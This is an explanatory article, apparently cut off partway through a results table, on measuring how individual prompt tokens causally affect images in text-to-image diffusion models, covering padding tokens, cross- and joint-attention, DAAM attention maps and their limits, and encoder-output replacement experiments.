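# Measuring the causal effect of individual text tokens on images made by diffusion models

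## How a prompt reaches the image and what a token's effect is

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its two main parts are a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors. Each vector belongs to one token, a unit of text that can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a special marker or filler. Measuring a token's causal effect means replacing its vector, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the resulting picture with the one the model makes from the original vector.

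Measuring a token's effect takes some care because the vector at one word's position can hold content from other words, and in some models the vectors keep changing while the image forms. What a replacement removes therefore depends on where in the process it happens.

### From text to token representations

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025), a study of how meaning spreads over the tokens of a prompt, uses the example prompt "a pool by a table". A tokenizer first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are often split. In FLUX, a family of image models from Black Forest Labs, "pelican" becomes "pe", "lic" and "an".

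Many image models take their text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its tokenizer also adds a start token before every text and an end-of-text token (EOS) after it. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that CLIP's training uses the vector at the EOS to represent the whole text. As a result, the EOS vector holds much of the prompt's meaning.

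After adding the markers, the tokenizer appends padding tokens (pads) until the prompt reaches a set length, because software processes prompts in batches and a batch needs rows of equal length. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) reports a default length of 77 tokens for SDXL, a model from Stability AI, and 512 for FLUX. If CLIP's tokenizer gives each word one token, a five-word prompt in SDXL has seven tokens including the two markers, followed by 70 pads. In FLUX, roughly 500 of the 512 positions would be pads. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 has 154 positions, 77 from CLIP encoders and 77 from T5, a language model from Google.

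Language models normally mask padding tokens to exclude them from the computation, but CLIP's text encoder does not. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the vector at a padding position can therefore hold information about the words before it, though image models differ in whether they use that information.

Newer systems often use a full language model as the text encoder, which introduces another kind of token, the template token. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, wraps the prompt in a chat format with a system message and role markers. After encoding, the pipeline discards the opening of this template and keeps the closing, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. The prompt "An apple" therefore reaches the diffusion model as seven vectors, two for the content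 and five for template tokens.

All these text encoders are transformers, stacks of layers that update the vector at each position with information from other positions. The vector that comes out at position i, written hᵢ here, is the token representation. It represents the token as it stands in this particular prompt, and how much of the prompt can get into it depends on the direction of the encoder. CLIP and Gemma (a Google language model that serves as encoder for the image model SANA) pass information one way only, from earlier tokens to later ones, while T5 passes it both ways:

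One-directional: hᵢ = f(t₁, …, tᵢ)

Two-directional: hᵢ = f(t₁, …, t_N)

where t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the padded input. In CLIP, then, the representation of "pool" can hold nothing of "table", which comes later. The representation of "table" can hold something of "pool", and the EOS something of every word. In T5, "pool" has access to the whole prompt. Kaplan and colleagues made this visible by having FLUX generate images from the representation of "pool" alone. With "a pool by a table" as the original prompt, the image showed a billiard table; with "a pool by a chair", a swimming pool.

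Testing the position of "pool" therefore tests whatever the encoder stored there, which may be more or less than the word's meaning.

### Denoising

The diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 3, each side of the latent is one-eighth the length of the image's, so a 1024 × 1024 pixel image has a 128 × 128 latent. The model cuts this latent into 2 × 2 patches, giving 4,096 image tokens.

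Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. The seed, a number that initializes the random generator, determines that noise. At each denoising step, the network takes in the current latent and the token representations and predicts what to subtract from the latent. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels. The number of steps is adjustable. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps to compare their model with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. FLUX.1-schnell, which its developers trained to work in fewer steps, needs four, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026).

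Strictly speaking, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are rectified-flow models. They mix an image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and learn to reverse the process. Researchers commonly call them diffusion models anyway, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does for convenience. The same tests apply to them because they also take in text vectors at every step.

The text encoder runs once, before denoising, and every denoising step starts from that same output. Changes the network makes at the text positions during one step therefore carry over to the next only through their effect on the latent.

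### Cross-attention and joint attention

Text influences the image through attention. For each position that is to receive information, the network computes a query vector. For each position that can supply information, it computes a key vector and a value vector. With these vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ contains one similarity score for every pair of query and key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the output at each position is a weighted average of the values. Models run many of these operations side by side, with separate learned projections, and each of them is an attention head.

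In cross-attention, the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. The attention map entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight given to the value of text token j at image position i (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*). Text positions have no queries, so the image does not change their representations, which stay the same in every layer and at every denoising step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) brought this design into latent diffusion. Most models that use it have a U-Net, a convolutional network, as their backbone, but PixArt-α adds cross-attention to a diffusion transformer (*DyDiT++*, 2025).

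Joint attention puts text tokens and image tokens into a single sequence, and every position both issues a query and supplies a key and a value:

A = softmax([Q_text; Q_image][K_text; K_image]ᵀ / √d)

The matrix A now has four blocks: text attending to text, text attending to image, image attending to text, and image attending to image. The layer updates the representations of both text and image tokens. Esser and colleagues introduced this design, called MM-DiT (multimodal diffusion transformer), for Stable Diffusion 3. They argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the model is not ideal. In their comparison, MM-DiT outperformed a transformer with cross-attention on every measure they tracked.

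In joint attention, text tokens have their own queries, so they can take in information from the image. Imagen, the Google model Hertz and colleagues used, has some layers that append the text to the keys and values of the image's self-attention. This resembles joint attention, but the text positions have no queries there, so they receive nothing and their vectors don't change. In a true joint-attention model, a token that holds nothing when it leaves the encoder can take up content in one layer and pass it on in the next, which a blank token in a cross-attention model cannot do. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text vectors inside a joint-attention model carry information about the current state of the image.

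FLUX uses joint attention in two kinds of block. The double-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image, as in Stable Diffusion 3, and the single-stream blocks that follow use the same weights for both. The table lists the six models that Toker and colleagues examined, plus Qwen-Image.

| Model | Encoder that supplies the token representations | Attention design |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | Cross-attention |
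| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | Cross-attention |
| LDM | BERT | Cross-attention |
| Lavi-Bridge (LLaMA-UNet) | LLaMA | Cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Joint attention |
| FLUX.1 | T5 | Joint attention |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Joint attention |

The models also differ in whether their text encoders were trained on the image task. Those in LDM and Lavi-Bridge were, while the Stable Diffusion and FLUX models in the table use existing encoders that were kept frozen, meaning unchanged.

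In several models, the prompt also reaches the image through a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. SDXL takes it from one of its CLIP encoders and Stable Diffusion 3 from both. In FLUX.1 it is the only thing CLIP contributes, and the network combines it with the timestep to adjust the computation inside its blocks, as *SHIFT* (2026) describes. Replacing token representations does not change this vector. Unless the experimenter replaces it too, some information about the prompt's subject can still reach the image, even with a clean filler vector at every position. The amount may be small, since Esser and colleagues describe the pooled vector as retaining only coarse information about the text.

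### The effect of a set of tokens

A causal effect here is the difference between two runs that share the same prompt, seed and settings but have different representations at chosen positions. The settings include the sampler, the number of steps, the image size and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the sampler pushes the image towards the prompt. Hertz and colleagues observe that different seeds give drastically different images for the same prompt, so if the seed also changed, changes that came from the noise would be wrongly attributed to the token.

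When an experimenter removes vectors from the encoded prompt, other vectors must replace them. Toker and colleagues encode a second input made only of padding tokens and take the replacements from the same positions. These clean pads contain nothing from the prompt, but they resemble the diffusion model's normal input because they come from the same encoder. Pads encoded with the prompt are called contextual pads, and they may contain some of its content.

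Now let h₁, …, h_N be the representations from the prompt and c₁, …, c_N the clean pads. For a set S of positions, let Y(S) be the outcome (a score for the image, say) when the positions in S keep their hᵢ and all the others receive cᵢ. Y(all) is then the ordinary run and Y(∅) the run with clean pads throughout. Two effects follow:

Removal effect: R(S) = E[Y(all) − Y(all without S)]

Keep-only effect: K(S) = E[Y(S) − Y(∅)]

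E is the average over prompts and seeds, and both terms inside a bracket use the same prompt and seed. Toker and colleagues, for instance, averaged over 500 prompts with ten seeds each. The keep-only effect includes the subtraction because a model given only clean pads still generates an image, and that image also has a score.

The run that removes S is also the run that keeps everything outside S. It follows that

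R(S) + K(all without S) = E[Y(all) − Y(∅)]

and that one set of images can serve two tests. An image made from the prompt tokens plus clean pads is a removal test for the contextual pads and at the same time a keep-only test for the prompt tokens.

R(S) and K(S) for the same tokens, however, can be completely different. Suppose Y is 1 if a pelican appears in the image and 0 if it does not, and only two tokens, a and b, affect whether one appears. The tokens might be redundant, so that either is enough to produce the pelican, or complementary, so that it appears only when both are present.

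| Tokens kept from the prompt | Y if a and b are redundant | Y if a and b are complementary |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the tokens are redundant, the removal effect of a is 1 − 1 = 0 and its keep-only effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Removing both tokens has an effect of 1, but an experimenter who only removed them one at a time would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with the pelican. If the tokens are complementary, a has a removal effect of 1 and a keep-only effect of 0. A removal effect of zero therefore means that the other tokens produce the same result without this one, though this token may still carry relevant information. Since the effects of single tokens need not add up to the effect of the pair, testing tokens one at a time cannot replace testing them in groups.

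### Where to intervene

The crudest intervention is to change the wording of the prompt. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it changes far more than one representation. A new word can alter the vector at every position with T5, and at its own position and all later ones with CLIP. An added word also moves every token after it to a new position. Hertz and colleagues generated a picture of a lemon cake, then prompted for other cakes with the same random seeds, and got pictures whose structure hardly resembled the original's. They also report that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape. The difference between two such images is the effect of changing the whole sentence, and there is no way to tell how much of it is due to the individual word.

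Encoder-output replacement avoids this. The encoder processes the original prompt, and the experimenter then replaces the chosen vectors once, before denoising begins. The other vectors keep their values, including any information they took from the tokens whose vectors were replaced. Toker and colleagues call this procedure intervention in the text encoder (ITE), although the replacement happens after the encoder has finished. The new vectors can also come from another prompt instead of clean pads. Li and colleagues, working with Qwen-Image, combined the content tokens of one prompt with the template tokens of another, with the seed and sampler fixed, to see which prompt the image would match more closely.

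Experimenters can also intervene inside the diffusion model. In the procedure that Toker and colleagues call IDP (intervention in the diffusion process), the model processes the full prompt and the input made only of pads side by side. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, the experimenter replaces the vectors at the chosen positions in the prompt's run with vectors from the same layer of the pad-only run.

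In a cross-attention model, this in-process replacement gives the same result as encoder-output replacement, because the text vectors never change after encoding. In a joint-attention model, the two procedures measure different things. A clean pad inserted after encoding can take up content from the image tokens or the remaining prompt tokens as early as the first block. Encoder-output replacement therefore measures the effect of the content the encoder put at a position, while in-process replacement also removes any content the diffusion model adds there later. A token can easily have no effect by one measure and a clear effect by the other.

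The general technique, activation patching, predates its use on image models. Toker and colleagues trace it to causal mediation analysis, for which Imai, Keele and Tingley set out a general approach in a psychology journal in 2010, and which Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In a neural network, the intermediate variable is an internal activation, which the experimenter can overwrite directly. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. Keep-only and removal tests are activation patching in which the second input is pure padding.

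### Outcome measures

We still have to define Y. The choice closest to the pelican example is a yes-or-no judgement. Kaplan and colleagues got these judgements from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and checked a sample of them against those of human annotators. Three automatic scores are also commonly used, but each has weaknesses that affect what a test can detect.

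The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP to predict whether an image and a text belong together, and the score relies on that ability. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) measures how much two sets of images differ in the distribution of their features, which a vision network extracts. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two individual images look by comparing their features in a vision network with weights fitted to human judgements. Lower values of KID and LPIPS mean greater similarity.

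CLIP score, LPIPS and KID do not fit the two formulas equally well. A CLIP score is computed for a single image, so it can replace Y directly. LPIPS compares a pair of images, normally one from the ordinary run and one from the altered run with the same seed. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a high value could mean that the pelican has disappeared or that it has moved to the other side of the lake. KID gives one number for a whole collection of images, so it cannot show what was lost for any particular prompt.

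## What attention maps show and what they leave out

A replacement test needs at least one extra image for every token or group of tokens under study. Attention weights take much less compute, because the model calculates them for all tokens at once while it makes an ordinary image. Each weight belongs to a position in the image, so researchers can draw the weights for one word over the picture as a heat map. These maps are good evidence of where a word's object lies but much weaker evidence of how much the word contributed, although researchers often read them as showing which word produced which part of the image.

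### How DAAM makes a heat map

The standard method is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which uses attention weights to estimate which parts of an image each word influences most. Tang, Liu and colleagues developed it on Stable Diffusion in *What the DAAM* (2022), after considering two more direct approaches. Computing gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, would have required a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel over all the denoising steps. Altering the input and comparing the results failed in pilot experiments because even minor alterations produced significantly different images.

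DAAM records the cross-attention weights while the image forms. For a given word, every attention head in every layer supplies a grid of weights at every denoising step, with one weight for each image position. The deeper layers of the U-Net have coarser grids, so DAAM enlarges all of them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, a smooth form of upscaling. It then adds them up:

D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y; head, layer, step)

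where F_k is an enlarged grid for word k and the sum runs over all heads, layers and steps. To turn this heat map into a mask, DAAM keeps the pixels whose value is at least a fraction τ of the highest value in the same map.

Because the threshold is relative to the map's own maximum, a word that receives very little attention still gets a mask. The usual pictures of attention maps have the same limitation. Tang and colleagues normalize each map separately for display, and they mention that the map for a comma in one of their examples is weak in absolute terms. Two such pictures show where the attention to each word is concentrated, but not which word received more.

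Summing attention over steps and heads also hides the differences between them. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) keep a separate DAAM map for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a final map hides how attention moved earlier. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of differences between heads. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both an animal and a computer mouse, and the DAAM map for "mouse" covered both. A map from the 30 heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, and one from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics covered only the device.

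### What the validation supports

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM as a segmentation method, meaning a method for outlining objects. They generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns. For every countable noun whose object appeared in the image, they outlined the object by hand. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU): the area that the mask and the outline share, divided by the area that either of them covers. These are the results for all nouns, in percent:

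| Method | Ordinary captions | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask covering the whole image | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, a segmentation model trained without labels | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM with τ = 0.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg, a segmentation model trained with labels | 71.6 | 70.9 |

Other parts of speech are harder to test this way, since nobody can say exactly which pixels belong to "running". Tang and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rate 2,800 maps, 200 for each of 14 parts of speech, on a five-point scale, with three raters per map. They discarded every map whose word at least one rater found too abstract. Six parts of speech had enough ratings left, with average scores between 3.4 and 4.2. Adjectives, verbs and nouns scored close to "good", while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues say this second test was meant to show that the maps are plausible.

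The segmentation scores are solid evidence that the map for a noun lies on the noun's object. They cannot measure what the word contributed to the image, because the test only requires finding an object in a finished picture. CLIPSeg scored higher than DAAM even though it had no part in generating the images.

The tests also cover only some tokens. The outlines cover only objects that the model drew, so that test has no cases in which a word's object is missing from the image. The ratings leave out words such as "the". Neither test covers start tokens, end-of-text tokens or padding, so DAAM has no validation for the tokens whose role is hardest to guess from the prompt.

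Better segmentation wouldn't change this. Park and colleagues averaged only the 30 most relevant of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 cross-attention heads and compared the result with DAAM on 100 images of single animals. At a threshold of 0.4, DAAM had an mIoU of 0.7540, the 30 most relevant heads 0.7765, and the 30 least relevant 0.6172. The heads clearly differ, but the gain over DAAM is fragile. At the same threshold, using 20 heads gave 0.7001 and using 40 gave 0.7412, both below DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same set of images.

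### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Token j contributes the vector Aᵢⱼvⱼ to the attention output at image position i, where Aᵢⱼ is the token's attention weight and vⱼ is its value vector. DAAM uses Aᵢⱼ and ignores vⱼ, although the contribution depends equally on both. A token with a large weight can therefore contribute less than one with a small weight if its value vector is sufficiently shorter.

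Here is an invented example with one image position, one head and three tokens: a start token, "pelican" and "lake". The last column gives the length of the change in the output when we replace "pelican" or "lake" with a clean pad, or the start token with a clean start token. We assume the pad has a value vector of zero and the same attention score as "lake".

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Length of contribution | Change after replacement |
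|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.21, 0.28) | 0.35 | 0 |
| "pelican" | 0.20 | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "lake" | 0.10 | (0, −6) | (0, −0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The start token receives 70% of the attention but contributes the least to the output. On a heat map it would be more than three times as bright as "pelican", although "pelican" contributes nearly three times as much.

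The zero in the last column arises because CLIP encodes text in one direction, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the start token, so its vector is the same for every prompt. If the input that supplies the clean vectors also begins with a start token, replacing one start token's vector with the other's changes nothing, whatever the weight.

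*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion consistently gives the start token a high attention value. The method drops this token and renormalizes the remaining weights before using the maps.

A likely reason is the softmax, which forces the weights at each image position to sum to one. Even a position where no token is relevant has to distribute all of its attention. If its scores for all 77 tokens of a CLIP prompt were equal, each token would get about 1.3%. A model can learn to avoid mixing in irrelevant tokens by sending the spare attention to one token that does little harm. A token that receives far more attention than its content warrants is called an attention sink.

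A sink can still affect the output because its weight reduces the weight left for other tokens. If we delete the start token from the example without replacing it, the weights of "pelican" and "lake" rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the output moves from (1.01, 0.28) to (2.67, 0). This change has length 1.68, far more than the token's own contribution of 0.35. The results of experiments that delete highly attended tokens therefore depend heavily on what replaces the deleted vector.

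To tell which token dominates an attention output, one has to multiply each token's weight by the length of its value vector, because a short value vector doesn't always make up for a large weight. In *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024) found that the start token inside the CLIP text encoder receives on average 20 times as much attention as other tokens. They proved that a strong enough sink makes the attention outputs at different positions nearly parallel, even when the other value vectors are considerably longer than the sink's. In their setting, if the other tokens' combined weight is a fraction ε of the sink's, the result holds even when their value vectors are about 1/√ε times as long as the sink's. With ε = 1/20, they would be about 4.5 times as long, but their contribution would still be only about 22% of the sink's.

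Even the product doesn't show which words the information in a token came from. Chefer and colleagues give the example prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", in which the token "cat" takes in information from "blue" during text encoding. Some of the blue in the picture may therefore come through "cat", but a heat map would show all of that attention as attention to the animal.

Finally, the image depends on many heads and layers, whose contributions can point in opposite directions. In the example, "pelican" contributes 0.60 to the second coordinate and "lake" contributes −0.60, so they cancel there. Several layers can also supply the same information, so removing one may make no visible difference. DAAM adds up the attention weights from all layers and steps. These weights are always positive, so they add to the total even when the vectors they multiply cancel.

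### Missing objects and similar words

These problems become visible when the model fails to draw something. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, Stable Diffusion was asked for a cat and a frog but drew only the cat. The map for "cat" highlighted the right region, while the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions because the image contained no frog. Someone who saw only the "frog" map could not tell that the frog was missing.

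They also found that a high peak in a map does not guarantee that the object appears in the image. A single image patch with a high attention value may reflect only part of a subject, such as a silhouette that resembles an animal's body. They therefore smooth the maps first, so that each patch's value also depends on its neighbours.

Two words can also have nearly the same map for reasons unrelated to their role in the sentence. Kim and colleagues studied prompts such as "a black car and a white clock", where one would hope that the map for "black" overlaps with "car" and not with "clock". They found that the similarity of two maps follows the similarity of the two token representations. The correlation was there at the first denoising step and weakened over time. Under certain assumptions about the queries, and apart from small error terms, they derived

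cos(map i, map j) = exp(−½ (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ W² (hᵢ − hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the token representations and W² depends on the attention head and on the spread of the image queries. The closer the two vectors, the more alike the maps. Grammar can enter this formula only through the representations, and there Kim and colleagues found little trace of it. Pairs that belong together, such as "black" and "car", were no more similar than pairs of separate objects, such as "car" and "clock". If two maps overlap, then, the reason may be that the encoder gave the words similar vectors.

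Overlap between the attention maps of two objects can help predict that one of them will be missing from the image. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts that named two objects, half of them pairs of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for pairs of the same kind and in 61% for the others. Average overlap was 46.7% for the first group and 22.9% for the second. The model drew both objects in 71.7 to 77.5% of cases when overlap was low and in 9.8 to 36% when it was high, depending on the type of pair. This is a correlation, so the overlap might cause the failure, or both might result from the similarity of the two words.

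### What happens when researchers edit the maps

The best argument for taking attention maps seriously is that changing them changes the image. Hertz and colleagues save the maps from one run and insert them into a second run with a different prompt, but keep the new prompt's value vectors. When they insert the maps from an image of a lemon cake, images of other cakes keep the original's structure. Inserting only the map for "butterfly" preserves the butterfly while the rest of the scene changes.

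The old maps can even override the new word. Hertz and colleagues varied the share of denoising steps in which they inserted these maps, from none to all. In one example, when they inserted the maps at every step, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle, the object in the original image. They attribute this to the maps constraining the geometry. Because the composition takes shape in the early steps, they recommend stopping the insertion partway through when the new object has a very different shape.

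Attention weights are part of the causal mechanism and strongly affect layout, but that doesn't mean the size of a weight measures a token's effect. In these experiments, the researchers replace the weights and observe the result, while a heat map only shows what the weights were.

Hertz and colleagues can also multiply the map of a single word by a factor c between −2 and 2, for example to make a ball more or less fluffy. This comes closer to measuring what a token does, because it scales the word's whole contribution, which becomes cAᵢⱼvⱼ. At c = 0, the token's direct contribution disappears. But the method measures the combined influence of the weight and the value vector, and the altered weights no longer sum to one, so the layer operates under conditions that did not occur in training.

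Chefer and colleagues intervene less directly. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, they find the subject whose attention map has the lowest peak and shift the latent to raise that peak. In their examples, this makes subjects appear that Stable Diffusion had left out. The result supports the view that a subject needs to receive attention early on. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the attention weight itself, because shifting the latent changes everything the network computes from it.

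Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the value vectors, which attention maps leave out. They fixed all cross-attention maps to those of the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and changed only the shovel's adjective. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and became wooden with "wooden". Since the attention weights were identical, the difference must have come through the value vectors. It may not have come from the adjective's own position, though, because the vector for "shed" also changes with the adjective. Researchers would have to replace the vectors one at a time to find out which position made the background wooden.

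These limits are not a serious drawback for finding objects. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) uses masks of the objects in generated images to build training data for a diffusion model. It gets the masks as a by-product of generation, by averaging the cross-attention maps from one layer of the U-Net and applying a threshold. A removal test could not have produced these masks, because it shows whether an object depends on a token and not which pixels the object covers.

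### The dispute in language research

Researchers had the same argument about language models some years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks, which process text word by word, on classification, question answering and inference tasks. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

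Attention did not reliably pass either test. For the first, they removed one word at a time, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order, averaged between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the dataset and class. For the second, they searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction the same. One negative film review scored 0.01 whether the attention was mainly on "waste" or mainly on "was". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006.

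They also repeated the tests with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention and the effect of removing a word was about 0.375 higher on average than with a recurrent network. A plausible explanation is that in a recurrent network, the vector at one word's position also contains information from neighbouring words, so its attention weight doesn't reflect that word alone. The text encoders of image models also mix information between words, so the lower correlation from the recurrent network is more relevant to them.

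Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They proposed four tests:

- comparing the model with one that uses uniform weights;
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds;
- testing frozen attention weights from trained models in a separate diagnostic;
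- training a complete model to produce alternative weights, instead of altering the weights of a finished one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter could sometimes find alternative weights even under the last condition, but those weights did poorly in the diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation. They did not claim that a large weight always identifies an important word.

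According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon. The survey also notes that changing attention weights without retraining the model can bias an evaluation. The same caution applies to edited attention maps in image models.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical objection. It questions why anyone would use attention to find which input tokens mattered most for a prediction when other methods exist for that purpose. Tang and colleagues gave two reasons for using attention with images: gradients required too much computation, and altering the input changed the whole image. The second problem makes it hard to compare two images pixel by pixel. It matters much less when checking whether a pelican appears, since the pelican can be in a different place in each image.

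### Using values and attention outputs

An obvious improvement is to include the value vectors. For one head, the size of token j's contribution at image position i is

‖Aᵢⱼvⱼ‖ = Aᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖

and one can draw this as a heat map just as easily as the weight. In the invented example, it would put "pelican" first and the start token last. It would still give the start token 0.35, however, where replacement has no effect at all. The measure also ignores direction, so it misses contributions that cancel, and it can't tell whether a token's content came from another word.

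The effect of replacing a token can differ from this measure even within a single layer, because the new vector changes the weights of all the other tokens. When the pad replaces "pelican" in the example, the start token's weight rises from 0.70 to 0.78 and that of "lake" from 0.10 to 0.11. The output changes by (0.78, 0.64), whereas the contribution of "pelican" was (0.80, 0.60). The gap is small here, but it would be larger if the replaced token had received more attention.

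*ConceptAttention* compares the outputs of attention, after the weights and values have been combined. It works on FLUX, a joint-attention model. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", which the method runs through the network as additional tokens. In each layer, these concept tokens take in information from the image and from one another. The map for a concept shows how similar its attention output is to the output at each image position.

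The gain is considerable. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, the method scored as follows depending on which vectors or weights it used:

| Basis of the map | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Value vectors alone | 29.68 |
| Raw attention weights | 59.90 |
| Attention outputs | 71.04 |

On PascalVOC photographs with several kinds of objects, attention outputs reached 51.39%, raw weights 27.04%, and DAAM, running on SDXL, 10.97%. Values alone did worst in the first comparison, so the advantage of the outputs comes from combining values with weights.

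Like the earlier tests, these measure location. The photographs were real, so no prompt had produced them. An attention output also blends the values of many tokens, so a close match shows what an image position contains but not which prompt token supplied it.

The method's design makes the difference between locating an object and affecting the image unusually clear. Concept tokens receive information from the image, but the image and prompt tokens receive none from the concept tokens, so adding a concept does not change the picture. The concept token for "cat" can therefore mark the cat precisely during generation without changing any pixels.

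## Replacing padding tokens after text encoding

Padding tokens have no meaning of their own, so they are a simple first case for a replacement test. If replacing them with clean pads after text encoding removes a pelican from the image, the original pads must have picked up information about the pelican from the rest of the prompt during encoding. In *Padding Tone*, Toker and colleagues ran this test on six models and found that padding matters mainly in models with text encoders trained for image generation. Experiments on first-generation Stable Diffusion models complicate this finding, because those models pad with the same token that ends the prompt.

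### The procedure

Encoder-output replacement needs two passes through the text encoder:

1. Pad the prompt to the model's fixed length N and encode it. This gives the vectors h₁ to h_N. The first k belong to the prompt and its markers, and the rest are contextual pads.
2. Encode an input that consists of N padding tokens. This gives the clean pads c₁ to c_N.
3. Splice the two rows as shown below, keeping every vector at its original position.
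4. Generate an image from each sequence with the same seed and settings.

| Image | Sequence that goes into the diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Full | h₁, …, hₖ, hₖ₊₁, …, h_N |
| Prompt tokens only | h₁, …, hₖ, cₖ₊₁, …, c_N |
| Contextual pads only | c₁, …, cₖ, hₖ₊₁, …, h_N |
| Clean pads only | c₁, …, cₖ, cₖ₊₁, …, c_N |

For the prompt "a pool by a table" in SDXL, k is 7 and N is 77, so the prompt-only sequence has seven vectors from the prompt and 70 clean pads. The image generated from clean pads alone is the control, and its score is the lower baseline for the other three images.

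The boundary between prompt and padding is easy to get wrong by one position. In the published formulas, the prompt part runs from index 0 to index k, which covers k + 1 positions for a prompt of k tokens. If k counts only the words, a CLIP model's end-of-text token (EOS) is treated as padding, and if k also counts the start and end tokens, the first pad is treated as part of the prompt. An error of one position would hardly matter for most tokens, but misplacing the EOS can reverse the result.

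Toker and colleagues define the clean input as padding from beginning to end, so the pads-only sequence has a clean pad in place of the start token. This may remove the attention sink in a CLIP model with cross-attention. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that the start token in Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives more than 0.9 of the attention on average. Beginning the clean input with a start token avoids the problem.

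Stable Diffusion 3 has separate padding in its CLIP and T5 positions, so both sets of positions need splicing. In models with a pooled embedding, the pads-only run must also take that embedding from the clean input.

### Results for six models

Toker and colleagues started from Parti, a collection of more than 1,600 test prompts. Image models' training data might have included those prompts, so the researchers sampled from eight of Parti's categories, had GPT-4o write new prompts of similar style and complexity, and checked the results by hand. This left 500 prompts. With ten seeds per prompt, each model generated 5,000 images per sequence, or 120,000 images for six models and four sequences. The paper's experiments took about 200 GPU hours in total.

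Their measures were the CLIP score and KID, which they computed between each set of altered images and the images from the full sequence. A lower KID means that the two sets are more alike:

| Model | Text encoder | KID, prompt tokens only | KID, contextual pads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
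| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
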